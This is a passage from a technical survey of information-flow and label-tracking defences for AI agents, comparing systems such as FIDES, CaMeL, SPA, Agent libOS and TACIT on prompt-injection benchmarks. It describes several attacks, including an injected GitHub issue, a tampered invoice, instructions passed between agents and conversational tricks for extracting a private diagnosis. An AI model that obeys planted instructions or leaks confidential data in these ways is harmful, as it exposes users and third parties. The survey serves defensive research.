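Without checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. With checks, neither planner allowed a successful attack, but FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Hiding data in variables therefore mainly helps an agent complete more tasks under the same rules.

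Some of the failures were correct refusals. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity policy should prevent if an outsider could have changed the file.

The attack results depend on favourable labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. In these tests, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, so the table gives little evidence of how well an agent works when data is hidden because it is confidential.

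Debenedetti and colleagues recorded two successful attacks on CaMeL in 2025, and Garby and colleagues explain why neither shows a failure of the tracking. In one, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file the attacker controlled. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a success for the attacker.

When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of them without policy checks and 37.5% with checks. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Randori completed 75% with its checks on, partly because its planner is allowed to declare chosen pieces of untrusted data trustworthy. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a defence that works within the ordinary tool-calling loop, reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo.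 None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but this version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw defence completed 59 and let four attacks through.

Labels are only partly responsible for these attack results. Garby and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the banking attacks (97 of 144 combinations of task and attack) need tool calls that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. An agent that commits to a plan before reading any untrusted data generally defeats these attacks without checking labels.

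Both systems use more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL needed 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES with GPT-4o used about 7,700 input tokens on an average banking task, compared with 1,000 for a basic planner that tracked labels. For office tasks, the figures were 8,600 and 4,300. Caching made most of these tokens cheaper.

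Token use rises further when a plan has to cover many possible situations. In tests with agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that CaMeL increased total input from 1.8 million to 3.0 million tokens and total output from 13,000 to 456,000.

AgentDojo gives every agent a fixed set of developer-written tools, so its results do not measure how these systems handle tools that the agent adds to its own library.

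### Labels at a gateway and in products

A company can track labels without rebuilding its agents by putting a gateway between each agent and its MCP servers. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents one such gateway, called SAMOS. Every tool call goes through it. The developer or administrator gives each tool a high or low label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to. SAMOS keeps a single label for the whole session and updates it after every call.

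Ntousakis tests the design on a known attack against the GitHub MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public code repository. One issue contains an injected instruction to collect personal information from the user's private repositories and publish it. SAMOS marks the session as public once the agent reads the issues, then blocks the agent's attempt to open a private repository.

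This is stricter than the usual confidentiality rule, which would let the agent read the private files and stop it only when it tried to publish them. The stricter rule ends the attack early, but it would also block a legitimate task that needs both a public issue and a private file. Ntousakis suggests that an agent could use a separate session for the public material. The thesis reports only this case and gives no task success rates.

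The case also shows a weakness of giving each tool one fixed label. GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private files, so no fixed label is right for it, and average_column has the same problem. Ntousakis proposes either splitting such a tool in two or having it report the label of what it has just read. The reported label is only as reliable as the tool's code, and SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly.

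Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company has begun to put labels into products. GitHub worked with Microsoft to extend its MCP server to return labels with tool results. Files from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, and files from private ones are labeled private and trusted. An experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, uses these labels to check later calls, but it covers only selected tools from that server. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can hide untrusted results in variables and query them through a quarantined model, much as FIDES does.

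Microsoft also gives an example of a leak without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its draft may be read only by people allowed to read both, and {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't send the draft to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have sent the reply automatically.

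To connect an MCP server that doesn't supply labels, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that computes the result's labels, and write or choose a policy. Nobody does this work for a tool that an agent writes itself. As a fallback, Microsoft suggests assuming that all of a tool's arguments flow into its result, that results from the open world are untrusted, and that results are private if the tool requires a login. For average_column, this fallback could wrongly label the average salary as public, because the file path is public and opening a local file may need no login.

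### Leaks through ordinary conversation

Most of this research concerns prompt injection, but an outsider may also get confidential data by asking for it cleverly. Shim, Karim and colleagues studied such requests in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026). In one scenario, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, wants to find out what it is. She might present the disclosure as joint work on a shared document, have the agent correct a list so that its edits show which entries are true, or make the request in one channel and receive the answer in another.

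One existing defence is an instruction to the agent's model to follow a strict procedure for obtaining consent. With this defence in place, the three approaches still extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items, because the model often failed to detect that anyone was asking for information.

Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, starts with a register of sensitive records, their owners and the people who may receive them. An interceptor outside the agent's model handles every tool call and tracks which records the agent has read. It allows messages to approved recipients and stops those to blocked ones. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, a separate language model compares those records with the proposed message and returns "safe" or "blocked". Leakage fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%, while the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared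 with 75.9% under the best of the older defences.

Shim and colleagues prove that no content from a protected record can reach an outside destination unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". The proof guarantees that the model is always consulted, but it doesn't establish how often the model is right. Their experiments suggest that both task completion and leakage depend heavily on the model's answers. When they replaced the model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When the rule instead allowed every such message, leakage from the shared-document approach rose to 24.9%.

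Each run with FlowSeal cost about 1.7 cents more and took 37% longer. FlowSeal was also overcautious. When the owner was willing to consent, agents with FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences.

Shim and colleagues argue that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks because a language model enforces its policies, but they did not test FIDES. Their account doesn't match the design Costa and colleagues describe, in which policy checks run outside the model.

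### Source labels, sinks and tool annotations

All these systems can give data the wrong label at its source. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although the sender may have shared the contents more widely. The payroll is harder to label because a CSV file has no recipients. If somebody exports it to a new file without a label, average_column will compute the average correctly and the system will release the result.

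The checks must also cover every sink, including those that don't look like sinks. Costa and colleagues mention that even a web search can have effects visible to outsiders, for example in a website's visitor statistics. Microsoft treats a link to an unapproved website as a public channel because displaying the link can send data out.

Label tracking can also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. The first asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats requests as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers then used a protocol that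 passes data between agents separately from instructions, with the data's labels attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the new protocol. A self-written tool that calls another agent could create the same vulnerability.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) also found that label tracking in the style of FIDES misses many flows. Its tool, NeuroTaint, reconstructs how data travelled through prompts, tools and memory during a run, and looks for decisions that the data influenced. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 for detecting flows from source to sink, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 penalises both missed flows and false alarms. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and it tests abilities that FIDES was not designed to have. NeuroTaint analyses a run only after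 it ends, so it can report leaks but not prevent them.

A tool's annotations must be accurate, but average_column has none that anyone has checked. Someone would have to give it two confidentiality labels before SAMOS could handle it, and FlowSeal assumes that tools work as intended. If the agent saves the average in a file on Monday, the label must still be attached when another task reads that file on Thursday.

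## Labels on stored and reused tools

If label tracking stops when a task ends, anything the agent saved loses its label. *Ghost in the Agent* includes a test case in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million for a project called Atlas. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves and uses the forecast.

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) write in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that CaMeL tracks data through one program and FIDES through one task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that without mandatory labels on memory, data leaks between sessions by default, because the system can't tell one user's preferences from a group's sensitive working notes.

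A saved tool raises three questions. What label should its source code carry if the agent had seen secrets when it wrote the tool? What label should its stored results carry? And which rules apply when another task or user calls the tool?

### Secrets in a tool's source code

The code of average_column contains nothing from the payroll. But suppose the agent has just read the payroll, where the highest salary is 183,000, and writes this tool:

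```
def pay_check(offer):
    if offer > 183000: return "above our current maximum"
    return "within our range"
```

If a tool's code contains the highest salary, anyone who reads the code learns that salary. Someone who can only call the tool still learns something about the salary from each answer, even if the offer they enter is public. A system that labels results only by the tool's arguments and the files it opens would mark these answers as public, because it doesn't account for the salary in the code.

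Garby and colleagues answer this question for LLMbda, their small language for agents. A conversation with the model has a label ℓ, the join of the labels of everything sent to the model. If the model replies with code, the code runs with a program-counter label of ℓ. The program-counter label records which data influenced the decision to run the current step, so everything the code computes has a label at least as restrictive as ℓ. A function also has a label, which applies whenever the program calls it, so every answer from pay_check would be secret. The noninterference theorem for LLMbda covers this rule.

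The rule is safe but can be stricter than necessary. If the agent wrote average_column after reading the salaries, even the average of the public survey would count as secret. The agent can avoid this by writing the tool before it looks at the data, since the tool needs only a file path and a column name. LLMbda also lets a program open a temporary copy of a conversation and discard it afterwards, which keeps secrets out of the main conversation. The theorem is about a program's run, so a tool library would have to save the function's label with its code.

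### The two checks in Agent libOS

In Zhang's Agent libOS, each running agent is a process with its own tools, permissions, memory and data labels. Writing a tool, loading a skill, starting a child process or restoring a checkpoint may let the model request new actions, but it does not give the process new permissions over existing files or services. A process does get rights over objects it creates.

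A request r from a process p must first pass this check, where ∧ means "and":

OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(C_p, r) ∧ ceiling(M_p, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

The process making the request must still be running, its capabilities C_p must cover the request, and the request must be within the limits M_p for the current task. A fixed policy or a person must approve the request, enough of the resource budget must remain, and the request must go through one of the runtime's own operations, such as its function for writing files. Because all six conditions are required, a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability, and a broad capability can't override a narrow task limit.

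A request that sends data x to a sink s must also pass a second check, where ∨ means "or":

FlowAdmit(p, r, x, s) = sources(x) = V ∧ labels(V) = ℓ ∧ (clear(s, ℓ) ∨ consume(release(p, x, s, V, ℓ))) ∧ integrity(ℓ) ⪰ minIntegrity(r)

The runtime identifies V, the exact versions of the sources behind the data, and combines their labels into ℓ. It delivers the data only if the sink has clearance for those labels or the runtime uses up a one-time release for this particular delivery. The data must also be trustworthy enough for the operation. The operator keeps a register of sinks, and the model can't influence whether a sink is trusted. By default, unregistered sinks can receive only data of normal sensitivity.

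Thursday's request to publish the average salary could pass the first check, since posting to the website is part of the agent's task. It would fail the second because the website is not cleared to receive payroll data.

### Tools, child processes and checkpoints

A model writes its tools for Agent libOS in TypeScript, and they run under Deno, a program that executes TypeScript code. A tool can't import other code or touch the runtime's internal objects, and it can reach the system only through the function libos.syscall. The runtime checks the form of each message sent through this function and passes it to the same components that serve the built-in tools, so a self-written tool goes through the same two checks as any other tool.

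This arrangement also helps with average_column, for which FIDES needs somebody to declare in advance which files the tool may read. In Agent libOS, the runtime handles each read and labels the tool's result, so the payroll average can be secret and the survey average public without a declaration. Labels in the agent's context are less precise. The runtime never drops a label just because the model seems not to have used the data, so an agent that has seen the payroll may be unable to publish even the survey page.

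A self-written tool belongs to the process that registered it. Later processes can get the tool through a skill, a checkpoint or an image (a saved template for starting new processes), but the runtime checks each call against the permissions of the process that makes it. If Thursday's agent isn't allowed to read the payroll, average_column can't read it when that agent calls it, even if Monday's agent was allowed to.

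Agents can also pass data to each other. Messages between processes keep their labels, and the receiver must have permission to receive data with those labels, so an agent can't remove a label by sending the payroll through a child process. A parent can give a child only permissions it holds itself.

A checkpoint saves a process and its children, including their memory, messages, tools and permissions, so that they can continue later. When the runtime starts a new copy from a checkpoint, it removes any permissions that have expired or been revoked since the checkpoint was saved. The rules on data flow stay in force. For example, if a company withdraws an agent's access to the payroll on Tuesday, a copy started from Monday's checkpoint will not have that access.

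Model output carries labels when it enters the runtime, but Zhang does not say whether a registered tool's source code inherits the labels of what the model had read. He mentions only that the source, a hash of it and some metadata persist. If the source doesn't inherit those labels, the model could write the highest salary into the code of pay_check, and the tool could then reveal it without opening a labelled file.

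### A release that works once

Sometimes the company wants to publish a secret figure. In Agent libOS, a person can approve an exact release if the operator has registered the destination to receive data this sensitive. The release is tied to the process, the operation, the destination, a digest (a short fingerprint) of the data, the versions of its sources, their labels, the limits of the task and a deadline.

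Suppose a manager approves publishing an average salary of 50,000. If somebody corrects the payroll before the agent publishes, the approval no longer applies, because the source has changed. The process can't pass the approval on or use it twice. If the system crashes and can't tell whether the figure was published, it treats the approval as used and doesn't try again.

The payroll and the average keep their secret labels, so next month's page needs a new approval. Permanently lowering a stored object's label requires a separate administrative capability, which the operator must deliberately grant. The model can't request this change through its memory tools. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, follows a similar principle for integrity and never relabels a stored item. If a user sees and confirms an untrusted item, the system makes a trusted copy and leaves the original unchanged.

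### How far the Agent libOS tests go

Zhang tested the Agent libOS runtime on 33 scripted tasks, in which a fixed plan replaced the model. The tasks included attempts to write and run tools, reuse checkpoints, start child processes and send data to sinks without clearance. Agent libOS passed the success and safety tests on all 33. All 119 effects it carried out were authorised, and it refused none of the 119 permitted attempts.

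These are good results for a test suite, but they are weak evidence of how often leaks would occur in use. If the 119 effects were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. But they aren't a random sample, because Zhang designed both the runtime and the tasks and could fix any faults that the tasks exposed. He says that the figures don't estimate risk in open use.

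Comparisons with weaker versions show which parts of the runtime the tasks test. A wrapper that passes each call straight to its tool carried out 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. Agent libOS carried out two when Zhang removed the separation between processes' memories, and one when he let copied processes keep too many permissions. It still carried out none when he removed one layer of approval, so these tasks provide little evidence about that layer. He did not test a version with only the information flow check removed, so it is hard to say how much the labels contributed.

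The tests with a real model consisted of 42 complete runs, all with the same model and settings. Only 12 formed the main safety test, while the other 30 compared two ways of showing tools to the model. The safety test covered four tasks, with three runs each: maintaining a code repository, issuing a refund through a customer website, reconciling conflicting research sources, and analysing data. Two of the four tasks included a planted instruction. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 22%. In the data analysis task, the model wrote a script that the evaluation never ran. None of the four tasks had the model save a tool and reuse it on more sensitive data.

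Zhang does not claim a noninterference theorem. Agent libOS is not an operating-system sandbox, so an approved shell command or outside program can act with the full rights of the account it runs under. A planted instruction can still change the agent's plan and may cause harm through actions that the task permits. The operator has to label the original data, maintain the register of sinks and set each task's limits. A mistake in any of these could leak the payroll without breaking a rule.

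### SPA and results that keep their labels

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) begins with an example about integrity. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has put their own bank account on the invoice. On Tuesday, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent could send the money to the attacker even if it ignores every instruction hidden in the invoice.

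Their system, SPA, lets an agent reuse earlier results without showing those results to its planner. It handles each request as follows:

1. The planner receives the request, the list of tools, the earlier requests, and a description of each stored result. It does not see the stored values.
2. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, display something, branch, or loop.
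3. A checker confirms that the plan is well formed.
4. A second checker works out a label for every value in the plan. It rejects the whole plan if a tool would get data that is too secret or too untrustworthy for it.
5. An interpreter runs the accepted plan exactly as written.
6. SPA stores the new results, each with its label and a description by the planner.

Each label is a pair (C, I) of confidentiality and integrity, but a higher I means more trustworthy, the reverse of the order used for T and U earlier. Two labels combine as

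(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

where ⊓ gives the most trusted level that is no higher than either input. For a step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, the checker computes

λ_eff = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here pc is the program-counter label, which covers any conditions that led to the step. A tool f may run only if

C(λ_eff) ⊑ C_in(f) and I_in(f) ⊑ I(λ_eff)

C_in(f) is the highest secrecy level that tool f may receive, and I_in(f) is the lowest trust level it accepts. The result gets the label λ_eff ⊔ λ_out(f), where λ_out(f) accounts for anything the tool reads from other sources. When a later plan retrieves a stored result, the result carries its stored label joined with the current pc.

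Suppose the agent computes the average salary on Monday and SPA stores it as secret. On Thursday, the planner receives a description such as "average salary from the payroll file" and writes a plan to retrieve and publish the figure. The checker rejects the plan before any step runs because it would send secret data to a public sink.

SPA also avoids two weaknesses of the CaMeL interpreter. It checks both branches of a condition before the program runs, so the check includes the branch that the program skips. It never sends the planner the reason a plan failed or requests another attempt, which removes the retry loop that could leak a secret bit by bit.

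### What SPA leaves to the operator

SPA handles stored results well, but it offers little for tools that the agent writes. Its plans can't define functions, so the agent uses tools that somebody has installed, and the operator sets C_in, I_in and λ_out for each one. If somebody installed average_column, the label of its result would depend entirely on λ_out. As with SAMOS, no fixed label suits both the survey and the payroll, so at least one result would get a wrong label, which SPA would preserve across every later task.

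In SPA, the question about source code comes up only in an optional mode that hides the real tools from the planner. In this mode, a model writes short functions to translate between imagined tools and real ones. SPA treats this code as untrusted and runs it in a restricted interpreter. About three quarters of the runs in this mode failed because the system couldn't match the imagined tools to real ones.

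Girrens and Wang state their protections as security goals and give no theorem. They trust the user's requests and the operator's policies.

### The cost of SPA's checks

To test reuse, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano did the planning. They tested each version of SPA against 949 attacks. The table leaves out the optional mode.

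| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Original AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning before reading any untrusted data stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. On the original benchmark, the label checks blocked the remaining four, all in one banking task, but reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. In the test with several requests, the 0.2% of attacks counted as successful is about two attacks. Girrens and Wang describe two that the benchmark counted as successful although SPA had rejected the plan, so the true number may be zero.

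Most of the lost tasks failed because of integrity rules. Many ordinary jobs require the agent to use something from an email or a web page in an important action, and SPA has no way to declare such a value trustworthy. A company that cares only about confidentiality could lose far fewer tasks, but the tests don't cover that case.

With the checks off, hiding stored values from the planner lowered completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time with the checks off and 89.9% with them on.

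Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks were a weak test of storage. AgentDojo's attacks are designed to redirect the agent immediately, and few would plausibly stay inactive until a later request. The findings are therefore better evidence that an agent can reuse labelled results than that the labels stop delayed leaks.

### Permissions and disclosures that outlast a task

GAAP, the system that Stanley and colleagues built for personal assistants, records what each outside party has received. Suppose an agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and in a later task the user asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, so GAAP gives it the passport number's label and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the number. Other designs that label only what the agent reads would need somebody to remember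 that the airline had the number.

GAAP asks the user when the agent first tries to share an item with a new party, rather than relying on a policy written in advance. It can save the answer for later tasks. A saved answer is much broader than an exact release in Agent libOS because it covers any disclosure from an item to a recipient, such as from payroll.csv to the company website. A user who permanently allowed that pair in order to publish the number of employees would also have allowed the average salary and the rest of the file to be published. The user can instead allow a disclosure just once.

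In GAAP, if a plan shows private data to the model and asks for a new plan, every call in the new plan inherits the labels of that data. This resembles the rule in LLMbda, but it applies to plans that run immediately. Stanley and colleagues contrast GAAP with coding agents that write their own tools as shell scripts, because GAAP depends on tools with well-defined interfaces and on descriptions of how those tools handle data. They expect a public community to write and check the descriptions, which could hardly happen for a tool that an agent has just written. If a service has no description, GAAP assumes it may return anything it has ever received.

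In the GAAP paper's tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data and lowered task success by up to 10%. Its guarantee holds even if the model is untrustworthy, but it doesn't cover anything the user types into the request. If a user writes "Ana earns 60,000", GAAP doesn't protect that figure.

### One label for a session or one for each item

Labels on stored results are only as accurate as the system's record of what went into them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine their inputs.

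A cautious system gives everything saved in a session the most restrictive label that appeared in it. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls this sound but impractical for interactive agents. A tool for formatting dates, written in the same session as a payroll report, would be labeled a payroll secret. AgentKernel instead labels each memory item according to the parts of the session that support it. This is far more usable, but an attacker may be able to craft text that hides where an item came from and so gets it too weak a label. AgentKernel accepts this risk and relies on a separate list of permitted operations as a second barrier.

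The system in *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each memory entry and records which earlier entries influenced it, with a weight for how strongly. An entry counts as untrusted if a chain of links whose weights all meet a threshold connects it to an untrusted source. In one experiment, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further step, so it is about 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.30, the system would have lost track of the source by then, so Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 for chains of that length.

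MemLineage protects integrity and leaves confidentiality to other systems, but the same weakness would matter for secrets. If an agent summarises the payroll, writes guidance from the summary and then builds a tool from the guidance, the tool could still contain a salary.

### Withdrawn access and tools that change

A label that is correct when the agent saves a result may be out of date by the time somebody uses it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey unconnected with Agent libOS, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that withdrawing access to a source stops future reads but doesn't affect copies the agent has already stored. If Ana loses access to the payroll on Tuesday, Monday's payroll average is still in the store. The system needs a separate rule for who may use that average, and it can't take back a figure that has already reached a reader.

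The survey also covers two systems that govern reusable skills. SkillGuard checks a skill's actions at run time against a declared list of permissions and what the user has granted for the session. SkillScope replays tasks to find actions they don't require, then modifies the skill to restrict those actions. Both could limit the damage from a badly written tool, but limiting a tool's actions doesn't replace labeling its data.

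Labels that an operator assigns by hand can also become outdated, because agents often revise their saved tools. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Any permission that relied on the old description may now be wrong. They suggest keeping an explicit description of what each tool reads, sends and changes, and updating it by comparing versions of the code and observing the tool's behaviour. The description will always be partly guesswork for services whose code outsiders can't inspect. A self-written tool is easier to describe, because its full source is in the library and a program can analyse each new version before it runs.

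## Checking tool code with types before it runs

Static information flow control checks a program's source code before it runs and rejects the program if any run could send a secret somewhere public. A rejected tool therefore never has access to sensitive data such as payroll records.

The method extends ordinary type checking, which stops a programmer from adding a number to a date, by making a confidentiality label part of each variable's type. Dorothy and Peter Denning described this kind of analysis in the 1970s. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned it into a type system and proved that the system prevents leaks into public variables. Myers (1999), in *JFlow*, added such types to Java in a language later called Jif.

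### The rule for assignments

A program may assign an expression e to a variable x only if

label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x)

Here label(e) is the join of the labels of all the variables in e, and label(x) is the label of x, which is fixed throughout the program. The program-counter label, pc, is the join of the labels of the conditions that surround the assignment. Constants have label L (public), and so does pc outside any condition.

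The rule stops an explicit flow directly. If `salary` has label H (secret) and `report` has label L, then `report = salary` fails because H ⊔ L = H, and H ⋢ L. It also catches the implicit flow from the first section:

```
report = "under 100,000"
if salary >= 100000: report = "100,000 or more"
```

The first line passes, since L ⊔ L = L. In the second line the text is still a public constant, but the condition reads `salary`, so pc is H. The join is then H, which may not flow into `report`, so the checker rejects the program.

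The longer version with the variable `low`, which gets past CaMeL's interpreter, also fails the type check, whichever label `low` has. If `low` has label L, the rule forbids changing it under a condition that depends on the salary. If `low` has label H, `if low` is a secret condition, and the rule forbids changing `report` under it.

Unlike the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, the typing rule lets a tool change a temporary variable under a secret condition, as long as that variable has label H throughout. The programmer doesn't have to write every label, because the checker can infer most of them from the few that matter.

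Volpano and colleagues proved that every program that passes the type check satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference, so an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes, as with LLMbda. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* explains the proof by comparing any two runs with the same public inputs. An expression with label L reads only public variables, so it has the same value in both runs. Code that passes the check under a secret condition changes only secret variables, so the two runs can take different branches without making their public values differ.

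Errors can leak information too. If average_column stops with an error when a salary cell is empty, what the program does next reveals whether a cell was empty. Jif therefore forbids assignments to public variables after a step that might fail because of secret data. Smith considers this quite restrictive in practice.

### Why some safe programs fail the check

Consider a tool that overwrites a secret before anyone can see it:

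```
report = salary
report = "See our careers page"
```

The public sees only the fixed sentence, but the rule rejects the first line. A more elaborate checker could allow this program, but no checker can be right about every program. Suppose a tool runs a public computation and then publishes the salary. The tool leaks only if the computation finishes. A checker that was always right could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. So any checker that always gives an answer and never accepts a leaky program must reject some safe ones.

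Unlike type checkers, ordinary security scanners look for known dangerous patterns and let everything else through. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that such scanners flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark, and missed 6–20% even in a benchmark built from the scanners' own warnings. Those programs had many kinds of flaws, so the figures don't measure data leaks in particular, but they do show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a program is secure.

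Smith distinguishes between helping programmers write secure software and stopping malicious software. A programmer can rewrite rejected code, or insert a declassification where the rule is too strict. For malicious software, the check has to be fully automatic and can't accept declassifications that the code itself requests. Usually only the compiled program is available. Tools that agents write for themselves fall between these two cases. The agent is untrusted, so its code can't declassify data for itself, but the source is available and the agent can rewrite a rejected tool in seconds.

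No single fixed label suits average_column, a problem that SAMOS and SPA leave open. In Jif, a function's type can give the result whatever label its input has, so the same code would produce a public average from the survey rows and a secret one from the payroll rows. If the label isn't known until the program opens a file, the program can hold the label as a value and compare it with others before moving the data. The compiler checks that the outcome of the comparison doesn't itself leak anything.

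Garby and colleagues chose run-time labels for LLMbda instead, because a model's code is often generated only moments before it runs. They point to JavaScript, where programs can also generate and run new code that an analysis done in advance can't examine. Two systems from 2026 avoid this problem by compiling each piece of code when the model submits it.

### TACIT's wrapper for secret data

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a system called TACIT in *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, which also appeared as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. TACIT uses a recent extension of the type system of Scala, a programming language Martin Odersky designed.

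An agent connects to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol and sends it Scala code instead of individual tool calls. The compiler checks the code, and TACIT runs the code only if it passes. Any ordinary agent can use TACIT, since only the code it submits has to be in Scala.

In TACIT, a program needs a capability to open a file, contact a website, run a command or print. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function might use. For example, a function that takes a string and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function with no capabilities in its type is pure, meaning it can calculate a result but can't affect anything outside itself.

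When a program reads a file from a folder the operator has marked as secret, it gets the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can't open the wrapper. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. The method accepts only pure functions, so code that handles the secret can't send it anywhere. The function may branch on the secret, but each branch can only return a value, which `map` then wraps.

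An acceptable version of the payroll tool could look like this, with `numbersIn` as a short function that extracts one column's numbers:

```
def averageColumn(csv: String, column: String): Double =
  val values = numbersIn(csv, column)
  values.sum / values.length

val payroll = requestFileSystem("/company") {
  readClassified("/company/secret/payroll.csv")
}
val average = payroll.map(csv => averageColumn(csv, "salary"))
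println(average)
```

TACIT prints to two places. The manager's screen shows the average, while the agent receives only the text "Classified(****)". Now suppose that on Thursday the agent tries to publish the figure:

```
requestNetwork(Set("example.com")) {
  payroll.map { csv =>
    httpPost("https://example.com/about",
             averageColumn(csv, "salary").toString)
  }
}
```

The compiler rejects this code because the function passed to `map` uses the network. Odersky and colleagues describe tests in which agents tried to print a secret key or write secret text to a file in the same way, and the compiler's error named the capability at fault. If the agent instead converted the wrapped average to text and posted it outside `map`, the code would compile but publish only "Classified(****)".

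The function averageColumn is the same in both programs, and it also works on the public survey. The survey isn't in a secret folder, so its contents are plain text, the average is a plain number, and the agent can publish it. Nobody has to declare in advance which files the tool reads, but the tool has to take the file's contents as its argument because the library has separate functions for reading ordinary and secret files.

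### Safe mode, the trusted model and saved definitions

Scala has features that would let a program get around these types, such as converting a value to another type without a check. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a restricted "safe mode" that forbids these conversions, reflection, and any library function that the compiler doesn't treat as safe. Some checks still happen while the code runs. For example, the compiler can't always determine a file's path in advance, so a program that requests a file outside its permitted folder gets an error when it runs.

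An error message could contain a salary, so TACIT also turns errors into ordinary values at run time, which it can wrap like any others. This is more permissive than Jif's rule, but it makes the guarantee depend on the runtime as well as the compiler.

Many tasks, such as summarising a complaint, require a model to read secret text. The agent's model usually runs in somebody else's data centre, and Odersky and colleagues treat it as a possible attacker. They therefore provide a second, trusted model that can run locally. The agent sends this model wrapped text and gets back a wrapped answer, which the agent can show to the user or save in a secret file without seeing it.

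Definitions can persist between calls in a named session, so an agent that defines the function averageColumn in one call can use it in the next. The compiler checks the new code against everything already defined. A wrapped value stays wrapped in later calls, but permission to use a folder ends with the block of code that requested it. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a secret contract and later calculates the summary's length. The user sees both results without their being revealed to the agent.

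This also removes most of the danger in a tool like pay_check, whose source code contained the highest salary. A model that has never seen the payroll can't copy a salary from it into a tool. The protection fails only if the figure reaches the model another way, such as in the user's message. However, a session does not store tools permanently, and the tests did not include tools that an agent saved for a later task.

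### How TACIT performed

For the main safety test, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of access keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. This made 131 trials for each model in each mode. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

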